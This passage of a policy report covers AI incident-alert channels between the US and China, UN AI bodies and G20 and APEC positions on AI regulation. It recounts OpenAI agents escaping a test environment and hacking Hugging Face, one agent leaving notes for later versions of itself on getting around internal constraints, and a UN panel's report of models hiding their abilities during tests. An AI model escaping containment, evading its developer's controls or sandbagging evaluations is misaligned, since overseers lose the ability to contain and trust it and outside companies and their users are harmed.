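4. The message reaches someone who can use it. Norway told Russia weeks ahead about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never got to the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack.
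5. The recipient verifies the message, or at least decides whether to believe it.
6. The recipient responds. It may have no power to make a private company disconnect its computers, or it may overreact and retaliate.

The steps also take time. If each one took four hours, a full day would pass between the incident and the response.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and tools for developers around the world. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, reconstructs the events. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

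The agents first tried to leave OpenAI's isolated test environment around 9 July. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face published a blog post saying that an autonomous AI agent system had hacked it. OpenAI realised only after this that the agents were its own. Its staff found clues in internal records on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two companies first spoke about the hack around 20 July, and OpenAI made its role public the next day.

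OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion, but the victim noticed and contained it. Attributing it took about a week. Earlier signs of trouble included notes an agent had left, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting around OpenAI's internal constraints. Satter and colleagues could not establish whether those notes were related to the break-in.

No official account gives the date when anyone in the US government learned of OpenAI's part in the hack. The government had probably heard of the hack itself by about 20 July, because Hugging Face had called the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch. But Hugging Face could not have told the FBI whose agents were responsible, and the FBI declined to comment.

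Whether the event met a "national security" threshold depends on what the threshold measures. If it measures harm to the other country, the event probably did not meet it, because an American company's agents had broken into another American company. An alert could still be justified because Chinese developers also publish their models on Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered a popular file could have reached users in China. If the threshold measures what the AI did, the event would surely qualify, because hundreds of agents escaped their developer and attacked an outside company.

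Nobody in Washington knew about the intrusion on 12 July, so nobody there could have warned Beijing that day. A warning then would have let Chinese developers check their files on Hugging Face and network defenders look for the same intruders in China. If OpenAI had told the government as soon as its staff found the clues, and the government had told Beijing at once, the warning would have arrived at least five days after the intrusion ended and two or three days before the news was public. It would still have had some value if it included technical details that OpenAI did not publish.

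The problem would have been worse if the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead. If Beijing had used the channel on 14 July to ask whether the intruder was American, Washington would have asked its military and intelligence agencies. They would have truthfully denied involvement, and Washington would have answered no. A week later, OpenAI's announcement would have shown that this answer was wrong. Chinese officials would have had to decide whether Washington had lied or did not know what its companies were doing, and they would have had less reason to believe the next denial.

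### The same accident in a Chinese laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in Chengdu tests an AI agent on a Friday evening. The agent escapes, and by Saturday it is inside an Ohio electricity company's office network. The company's security staff find it that day and trace it to computers in China.

Once the laboratory notices the incident on Sunday, Beijing might learn of it faster than Washington learned of OpenAI's. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious incidents to the authorities within one to four hours, depending on the operator. But the rules seem aimed mainly at damage to an operator's own systems, so the laboratory might argue that they don't apply.

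Deciding whether to warn Washington would be harder. An official in Beijing would have to admit that a Chinese laboratory had a model capable of breaking into an American utility and had failed to contain it. Colleagues might object that Washington would use the admission to justify more chip controls, and the argument could delay the decision until Tuesday.

By Tuesday, American agencies have spent three days investigating a Chinese intruder in an energy company's network. They already believe that hackers working for the Chinese state have hidden in such networks to prepare for a conflict, so a message that day calling the intrusion an accident would look like an excuse. The same message on Sunday, before any American accusation, would have been easier to believe.

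It would help even more if Beijing listed every American computer the agent had entered, including some that the defenders had not found, and explained how to shut the agent out. A real attacker that wanted to stay in the network would be reluctant to send such a message, because it would lose its access. American officials could check the list within hours, although they could not rule out that Beijing had left something off.

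Open-weight models make the reversed case even harder. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it for an attack, the developer may never hear about it. Bessent told Axios he thought Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. Some Chinese developers may not know how powerful their models are either. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results with a release in the past year, according to a column carried by Jewish World Review. The other five may test privately, but outsiders cannot tell.

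### What earlier channels did

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 because communication between them had been slow during the Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces it to an American paper of December 1962 on reducing the risk of war through accident or miscalculation. The hotline was a teletype rather than a telephone, and neither side had to use it. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, and planes took off from an American carrier. Soviet commanders could see the planes but could not tell their purpose, so President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate.

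Later agreements added duties to the line. Under the 1971 accident agreement, each side must immediately notify the other of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war. The side that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. This agreement comes closest to what an AI channel needs, because it covers accidents and requires the owner to act as well as notify the other side. But there is little public evidence of how the accident clause would work in practice, because neither side is known to have used it.

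The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches has a much longer working record. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the centres that carry the launch notices. The two countries agreed to set up these centres in 1987. They operate around the clock and exchange short messages in a set format.

| Arrangement | What triggers contact | What it requires | Record |
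| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Leaders' judgement | Nothing beyond keeping the line open | Leaders used it in the 1967 war and later crises |
| US-Soviet accident agreement, 1971 | Unexplained nuclear incidents and possible false warnings of attack | Immediate notice; making the weapon harmless | Little public evidence on accidents |
| US-Soviet launch notifications, 1988 | Every launch of a long-range land-based missile or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area | Routine use for decades |
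| US-China maritime safety agreement, 1998 | A regular schedule of meetings | Talks between officers | Suspended in 2022, resumed in 2024 |
| US-China defence line, 2008 | A request for a call | No firm duty to answer | China did not take the call in 2023 |
| US-China cyber commitment, 2015 | Requests for help with malicious cyber activity | Timely responses; a hotline for disputes | The dialogue lapsed after 2017 |

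The United States has had more trouble reaching China in a crisis than reaching Moscow. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart on the line built for such crises. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recounts that the Chinese armed forces did not connect the call. China said afterwards that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

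The 2015 cyber commitment, remembered for its promise not to steal trade secrets, also set up a smaller version of the channel now under discussion. Each government agreed to answer the other's requests about malicious cyber activity and to use a hotline for disputes over those requests. Officials met several times before the arrangement faded under the first Trump administration. Kimmel thinks the promise on theft was unenforceable because it depended on an attacker's intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge that.

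The launch notifications avoid this problem because they cover every launch of the listed kinds, so nobody has to decide whether a launch is serious or well meant. The sender owns the missile and knows where it is going, and the recipient can check the notice against its own satellites and radars. Officers send these messages on ordinary days, so they don't have to learn the procedure in a crisis. Routine low-level exchanges also seem to survive political disputes better than calls between ministers. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices.

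Even regular meetings with China have sometimes been interrupted. Beijing suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the latest took place in the same week as the presidents' November summit. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* uses the maritime agreement as its model and concludes that talks between the two countries last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

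An AI channel could copy the set format, permanent staff and regular practice, but it would lack the missile agreement's main advantages, because governments do not own the AI systems involved and cannot use satellites to see what an agent was told to do.

### Objections to sending alerts

An alert could show a rival that a laboratory's containment failed, roughly what its model can do and perhaps which software let the agent through. Donald Trump said after the September summit that the United States was far ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with technical information that is not sensitive. That would work for most alerts, since a victim needs to know which computers to clean, not how the model was trained. It works less well when the agent used a flaw that nobody has repaired, because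 a warning precise enough to protect the recipient would also help the recipient's hackers find the flaw.

A more basic difficulty is that companies hold the information about AI incidents. Al-Sayed argues that a channel modelled on the nuclear centres would be pointless without state regulation of AI companies, since those centres pass on information about weapons that governments control. She also worries that talks between states could distract from the developers' own responsibility. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore also sees the private sector as the missing element.

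Requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their governments would not be enough. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fifteen days is too long for a foreign government trying to work out whether it is under attack. A deadline also starts only when the company notices the incident, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's first lost week. To prevent that delay, the law would have to require companies to monitor their tests as they run.

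A rival might also exploit the warning. It could publish the message to embarrass the sender, keep asking questions to learn about the sender's laboratories, or attack while the sender was busy. It could also send false accident reports to cover real attacks. Governments can limit the first two abuses by agreeing to keep messages confidential and by answering only questions about a specific incident. They can do little to prevent false reports, but a rival could lie without a channel too. Officials can place little trust in an accident report that reveals nothing useful.

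Even some opponents of AI agreements accept the idea of a crisis channel. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* says that such channels would not constrain American developers. It warns, however, that talks could drift towards enforceable limits, noting that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. That is a reason to keep the channel's rules separate from any negotiation over limits, and this separation would also suit Beijing.

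### What the channel should require

Most published proposals begin with definitions. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a technical event could still look like an attack unless the two countries share criteria for an alert and an understanding of the response. Sun wants named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also recommends a common way to define urgent safety concerns. Godek and Elmgren would add routine information exchanges and a joint review after each incident, and would include technical officials and industry representatives in the working groups.

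"National security" is a poor trigger for an alert because each government would interpret it to suit itself. A better trigger would describe facts that an engineer could establish on the first day, such as that an agent is running outside its developer's control and has entered, or is trying to enter, computers in the other country. A government would then have to send an alert even if the damage looked small. The trigger should not be much broader. If laboratories recorded 300 minor escapes a month and reported them all, the duty officers would get ten alerts a day and might miss a serious one.

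The first message should also be allowed to be incomplete. A government might report that a private developer's agent left a test environment at 02:00, that no government body directed it, that the agent has reached the listed addresses and that another message will follow in six hours. A government that cannot yet answer a question should say that it is checking with its laboratories. That would avoid the false denial in the Hugging Face example, provided the laboratories had to answer their government within hours.

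Military incidents need a faster channel. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people could intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. His American co-author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, would also require a human to authorise any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Such attacks are especially dangerous, Al-Sayed explains, because nuclear and conventional command systems share some equipment, and the 2022 American nuclear policy suggests that the US might respond to some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. If leaders have only minutes, a phone call may come too late, and a rule that keeps AI agents out of those systems would protect both countries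 better than a promise to explain afterwards.

Gilad Abiri makes a similar point about civilian AI in a *Caixin* column of November 2026. Notification works only after something has gone wrong, so he wants the two governments to turn next to discussing what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would be much harder to agree on. In the meantime, the two governments could send each other a test message every week and rehearse an invented incident twice a year, which would at least show whether each side responds.

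## The United Nations panel and Global Dialogue

A channel between the United States and China would do little for the other 191 members of the United Nations, although their banks and hospitals run much of the same software. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each member has one vote, set up two bodies to serve all members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither body can make rules. At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, developing countries spoke far more about being left without AI than about losing control of it.

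### What resolution 79/325 set up

UN members had promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and took another 11 months to settle the details. The UN General Assembly adopted these without a vote on 26 August 2025, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325.

The panel's 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may report that safety tests are unreliable but may not recommend a law requiring better ones.

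TRT World's *UN steps in to help governments regulate AI as fears grow* describes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a partial model. Governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to disown the findings. Resolution 79/325 gives governments no such say over the AI panel's reports, so the experts can work faster, but no government has endorsed what they write.

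The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary on their own authority rather than a communiqué. The co-chairs for 2027 are also to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may decide at that review whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

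The resolution provides very little money. UN staff are to support both bodies "within existing resources". States, companies and foundations may add voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public.

Both bodies also have to leave out military uses of AI, which states discuss in separate UN talks. For example, the panel can study how a model finds flaws in a hospital's software, but not how an army might use the same model to attack the hospital.

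### The vote on the panel

Secretary-General António Guterres chose his 40 nominees from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technology, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 states in favour, the United States and Paraguay against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not take part. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the American newspaper The Republic.

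The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone the technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* records that in July Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, answered the complaint about the mandate by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on economic and social problems.

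The American delegate also accused the UN of trying to regulate AI, though neither the panel nor the Dialogue has the power to do so. The objection makes more sense as a concern about later regulation, since an official scientific finding that frontier models are dangerous would strengthen the case for rules. It is still odd that the United States let the resolution pass without a vote and objected only when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's members.

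Ukraine's reason was much narrower. It supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, saying he helped run a large state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Britain voted for the panel but urged its members to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

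### What the panel found

Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel wrote its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in about six weeks and released it on 1 July. Ressa told the Dialogue that the report contained the minimum all 40 members could agree on, "the floor of our concern". The United Nations expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

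That minimum includes a warning, quoted in UN Geneva's *AI Governance*, that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Bengio told delegates there was still no known technical way to guarantee that an AI system will follow human instructions, and that some models had recognised tests and hidden their abilities. The panel's working group on security listed loss of control among several ways AI can fail to behave as intended. It also cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents already in use succeeded up to 84% of the time.

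Other findings concern people who rarely come up in talks between great powers. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia with seven to nine million speakers, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". Patients who had received antibiotics were told in translation that they had received intravenous insecticides. In 11 countries of the Global South, an estimated 1.2 million children have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes.

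The panel is more cautious about jobs. Employment of young Americans has fallen in relative terms in the occupations most exposed to AI, but studies in Denmark found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Nearly all this evidence comes from rich countries and formal employment, so it reveals little about places where most people work informally.

AI computing power is concentrated in the United States and China. The panel puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

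Participants in an expert meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw governments' and scientists' views of AI risk converging, partly because the panel and the *International AI Safety Report* list many of the same dangers. The agreement between the two reports is less impressive because Bengio leads both. But the panel's other 39 members, some of them from industry, had to accept its text, and they had reasons to resist exaggeration.

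### The first Dialogue

Delegations from 163 of the 193 UN members attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. All members could attend, and several speakers described it as a meeting of all 193. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting had four themes: AI's effects on society, the gap between countries in access to AI, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight.

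The consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, data, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups, including companies and researchers, put safety first.

Governments' statements in Geneva fit that ranking. Most countries had three minutes before the organisers switched off the microphone, so speakers had to choose what to raise. The table gives six statements from the transcripts of the two days. The second transcript is the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

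| Speaker | First risk named | Risks named next | Weapons or loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | Deeper divides between countries, in computing power, data and language | Suffering harms from technology that others designed | No |
| Costa Rica | Dependence on systems that a few countries design and profit from | People without internet access | Cyberwar, near the end |
| Pakistan | A widening gap in capability | Job losses, biased systems, extraction of data, new dependencies | No, though it wants humans in command |
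| Iraq | Lethal weapons | Harm to children and families | Weapons, first |
| Georgia | Distortion of reality on a scale that destabilises the world | Losing control of language and culture; concentrated power | "Existential risks", in passing |
| European Union | Manipulation and exploitation of children | Criminals damaging power grids | No |

Kenya, Costa Rica and Pakistan all put exclusion or dependence first. Mali's minister began with who controls data, then warned that systems trained on unrepresentative data can worsen discrimination. Language also came up often. Guatemala, for example, wanted AI to work in indigenous languages. Jobs were less prominent than one might expect, and Pakistan named them only as one item in a list.

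Iraq is a clear exception because it raised weapons first, at a meeting that was supposed to leave them out. Eswatini came closest to the scientists' worry about control. It first spoke about cultural uniformity and dependence on foreign technology, then insisted that AI systems must not determine "their own growth path outside clear human authority".

These statements are weak evidence that developing countries care little about weapons. The session's title was about sharing AI's benefits, many delegations sent their digital ministers, and military uses were outside the Dialogue's mandate. Most developing countries must also be among the many states that have called for negotiations in the separate talks on autonomous weapons. The silence about loss of control is stronger evidence of low concern, because that subject was within the mandate and Bengio had raised it from the same stage on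 the first morning.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser. She talked mainly about spreading American AI and argued that only voluntary cooperation between governments and companies could keep up with new dangers. China's minister for industry called the UN the main channel for governing AI. He mentioned "unforeseen" risks without naming any. He also said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI and that Chinese open-source models had made it cheaper. His points about equal rights, cheaper AI and the UN's role suited an audience worried about access, as well as Chinese developers.

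The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports four areas of emerging agreement from the co-chairs' summary. AI can help development if countries build capacity as well as gain access. Large divides persist in computing, data and skills. Human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout an AI system's life. Finally, no government or company can govern AI alone.

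None of the four areas of agreement mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include bans on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They also wanted bans on mass biometric surveillance and on systems that manipulate people, but the four areas include none of these bans.

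### Why developing countries ask for capacity first

The simplest reason is that most of them have very little AI that they could lose control of. Costa Rica's minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, receive about 1% of global investment in AI. Uganda's minister put Africa's share of the world's AI computing power at less than 1%. A health minister whose country has too few doctors may reasonably worry more that a diagnostic tool will never arrive, or will work poorly for their patients, than about an accident at an AI laboratory in California.

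Three and a half weeks before the Dialogue, the American order against Anthropic's models had shown that dependence is a more immediate danger than it may sound. Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law, but did not name the order. The wording would also suit China, which supports the group, in its dispute over chips.

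Some governments also fear safety rules. Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister said his country lacked scale but had to meet the same high standards as richer countries, forcing it to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind".

Ressa told delegates that most of their countries could not yet test, audit or govern AI systems on their own terms. If a new global rule required every government to test AI systems before hospitals could use them, a rich country might assign 50 engineers and finish in a month. A country with two qualified engineers could take two years, and its hospitals would have to wait or ignore the rule.

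Capacity and safety therefore overlap more than the ranking suggests. Cambodia asked for technical training for regulators and cooperation on monitoring incidents, both of which would make its people safer. But governments also asked for data centres and computing power, and Zimbabwe promoted its funds for startups. These would help economies grow but do little to stop an attack on a power grid, and badly protected data centres would give attackers more targets.

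Guterres told the Dialogue that he would soon send the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing. More than 20 states had already nominated centres for a network to share training and expertise. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026). Pakistan's minister called inclusion without investment an empty promise.

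### The Security Council

The Security Council can discuss military AI and adopt decisions that bind every UN member. Geo News' *UN establishes expert panel to guide global governance of AI* (2025) dates the Council's first formal meeting on the subject to 18 July 2023. Britain chaired it, a few months before hosting the Bletchley summit. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, while Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss the subject.

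The United States put AI on the Council's agenda again in December 2024, and South Korea did so in September 2025. None of the three meetings produced a resolution. Five countries can veto a resolution, including the United States and China. Most frontier developers are in those two countries, so either government could block a binding rule for those developers. The debates let governments and invited scientists describe dangers to international peace, including military ones, which the panel and the Dialogue have to leave out.

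### Guterres's call for a framework

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale* reports that he suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks, and minimum requirements for independent supervision. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

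Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have answered him publicly by early December. Washington would probably refuse. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in February that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports, and Trump has not changed that position. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) reports that a State Department official rejects common standards but sees some use in coordinating on actual harms. That position might leave room for exchanging information about attacks, though not for an inspectorate.

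China would probably find the framework easier to accept than the oversight. It has asked for UN leadership since at least the 2024 Geneva talks, but independent oversight could mean letting foreigners examine Chinese models before release.

Several other governments had wanted something similar before Guterres spoke. At the July Dialogue, Luxembourg's prime minister said states must be ready to agree on binding rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. Algeria wanted a global agreement, and Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a possible AI treaty. These statements suggest a majority in the Assembly is possible, but they predate his call and do not commit any government to its deadline.

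Oversight would be the hardest part to build. If the framework required an outside team to test every new frontier model for hacking ability before release, the team would need the developer's cooperation, access to the model without its public safeguards, and permission from the developer's government. The American order in June had shut out even Britain's AI Security Institute. The Assembly could pass the framework by majority vote over American objections, but its resolutions could not force a company in San Francisco to admit the testers.

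### Too slow, or the only place with a seat for everyone

The UN panel published its first report 21 months after the UN promised to create it. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of eight to more than 30 over those 21 months. A framework that governments began drafting in 2024 would have described much weaker systems than the ones it had to govern.

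Smaller groups can also be slow, as the long gap in the US-China talks shows. The UN has also become faster. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads its telecommunications agency, told the Dialogue that the UN took a decade to hold a world summit about the internet and about three years to hold one about generative AI. The G7's finance ministers responded even faster to Mythos.

Breadth is probably the more serious problem. In two days the Dialogue covered children's toys, crop forecasts, water use, indigenous languages and deceptive models. Three-minute statements from all 163 delegations would have taken more than eight hours. Fewer than 60 speakers had a turn in the governmental segment before time ran out. The co-chairs apologised to the rest, who could email their statements.

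The argument for universal bodies is that AI failures also harm people in countries that other meetings leave out. The minister from the Maldives, which has about half a million people, asked the countries that build frontier AI to make it "a bridge, not a wall". No G7 summit or US-China dialogue is likely to invite him. Attendance also affects which risks are recorded. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng would be unlikely to discuss a bad translation that could poison a patient in Eritrea, because it does not threaten American or Chinese security.

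However, a seat does not give a small state any influence over the developers. The participants whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would produce much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions.

That division of labour is sensible. A small group with technical staff is much better placed to agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, while a universal body can better establish who is being harmed and whether the resulting rules are usable in Malawi. But it leaves the weaker states dependent on decisions made elsewhere, which was their complaint in Geneva.

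The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, could use their mandate to seek "common understandings" on something narrower than a framework, such as how a government learns that a foreign company's AI agent has entered its networks. Even Australia learned of the Medicare breach late, and a small state with fewer specialists might never discover a similar one. Cambodia's proposal on monitoring incidents would be a starting point and might even fit Washington's interest in actual harms.

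## Competing agendas in the G20, APEC, BRICS and China's new organisation

In 2026 the United States chaired the G20 and China chaired Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. This gave each government a year to promote its own concerns about AI. Washington worries most that rules will hold the technology back. Beijing worries about losing control of AI, but also about countries that cannot get it and about the American restrictions that keep the best chips out of China. It raises the last two concerns mostly in forums to which the United States does not belong.

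### The Carolina Principles

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They agreed on a long statement about innovation and a shorter set of principles for governing new technologies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

The shorter text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), makes 24 recommendations that cover a technology from basic research to general use. It recommends that governments fund research, simplify grant paperwork, let companies test products under temporary exemptions from some rules, and buy new products to create an early market. Under the principles, governments should rely on a sector's existing rules, such as those for medical devices, and write new ones only to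 fill gaps. They should also consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption".

If a regulator takes six months to check an AI tool that would find 100 extra cancers a month, the delay leaves 600 cancers undetected. A regulator who thinks only about faulty software will overlook them. The regulator has to weigh those missed cancers against the harm that the check prevents, which may include a rare catastrophe. Nobody has a reliable figure for that, so officials will tend to give more weight to the harm they can count.

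The principles never mention AI by name, and they use the word "risk" four times without identifying a specific danger. One use is in an argument that pilot projects may deserve faster approval because supervised testing environments "carry lower risk". That is true of a drone flying over an empty field but much less obvious for AI agents, since the Hugging Face break-in and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal both began as a company's own tests.

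The longer text, the G20's innovation statement (2026), repeatedly says AI should be "secure and trustworthy" but does not mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The only weaknesses it calls systemic are in industrial supply chains.

Two sentences in the ministers' text bear on the dispute between Washington and Beijing, though neither creates any obligation. The ministers recognise the importance of enforcing trade secret protections, which Washington could cite when it accuses Chinese companies of distillation. They also encourage all members to promote access to trustworthy AI models, which Beijing could cite when an American company refuses to serve Chinese customers.

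#### Who agreed, and to what

US commerce secretary Lutnick said that all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the principles (The Star, *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, 2026). The texts list no signatories and were issued only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", so a member could have been absent. Trump had said in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

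The Star also reports that the principles tell governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the published text is less strict. Governments can keep any AI regulator they already have, and the principles are to apply "in a flexible manner".

That flexibility allowed the European Union to agree to them while enforcing its AI Act. But Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice president for technology, said after the meeting that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely, and that agreement among so many countries was not easy.

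China had little to lose by agreeing, since the text does not restrict anything Chinese companies do. It also includes a call to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, a phrase that appears in China's own documents on AI. The United States wants sovereignty so that the United Nations does not write rules for American companies, while China wants it to keep the United States from writing rules for Chinese ones.

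G20 leaders are due to consider the principles at their summit in Miami in mid-December. If they adopt them, the principles will have the backing of presidents and prime ministers but will still not be binding.

### Why Washington opposes common rules

On 13 September, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) adds that he blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also argued winning the race would help to deal with the risks.

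How a rule would affect the United States' lead depends on who obeys it. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and a rule requires three months of outside testing before release. If both countries comply, both release three months later and the lead stays at six months. If only American companies comply, the lead shrinks to three months. Trump's argument therefore assumes that China would cheat, or that a rule would slow American companies more. Neither assumption is far-fetched, because the two governments have no agreed way to check each other's laboratories.

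The claim that winning reduces the danger is weaker. A country with the best models can build better defences and has more influence over technical standards. But being ahead did not help OpenAI contain its agents, and a developer rushing to stay ahead has less time for testing.

Trump took the same position at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports him saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and will not allow it. He also admitted that AI had "some bad elements", but did not say what they were. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) lists dangers that concern both powers, including attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and agents that escape control.

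News outlets disagree about whether Trump opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation in the speech. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* and Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* both report "robust". Opposing "robust" regulation would rule out strict American rules, which opposing only "globalist" regulation would not. "Globalist" fits better with his long-standing objection to international governance of AI.

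A day later, back in Washington, he suggested "joint guardrails" with China, as Townhall's *Trump Touts Asia Wins As Rubio Fires Back at ‘Absurd’ Criticism* (2026) reports, and spoke in favour of moderate safety regulations. The apparent reversal makes sense if he cares more about who writes the rules than about whether any exist. A rule he negotiated with Xi Jinping would cover the one country close enough to overtake the United States, whereas one from a large majority of states might constrain American companies while Chinese ones quietly ignored it.

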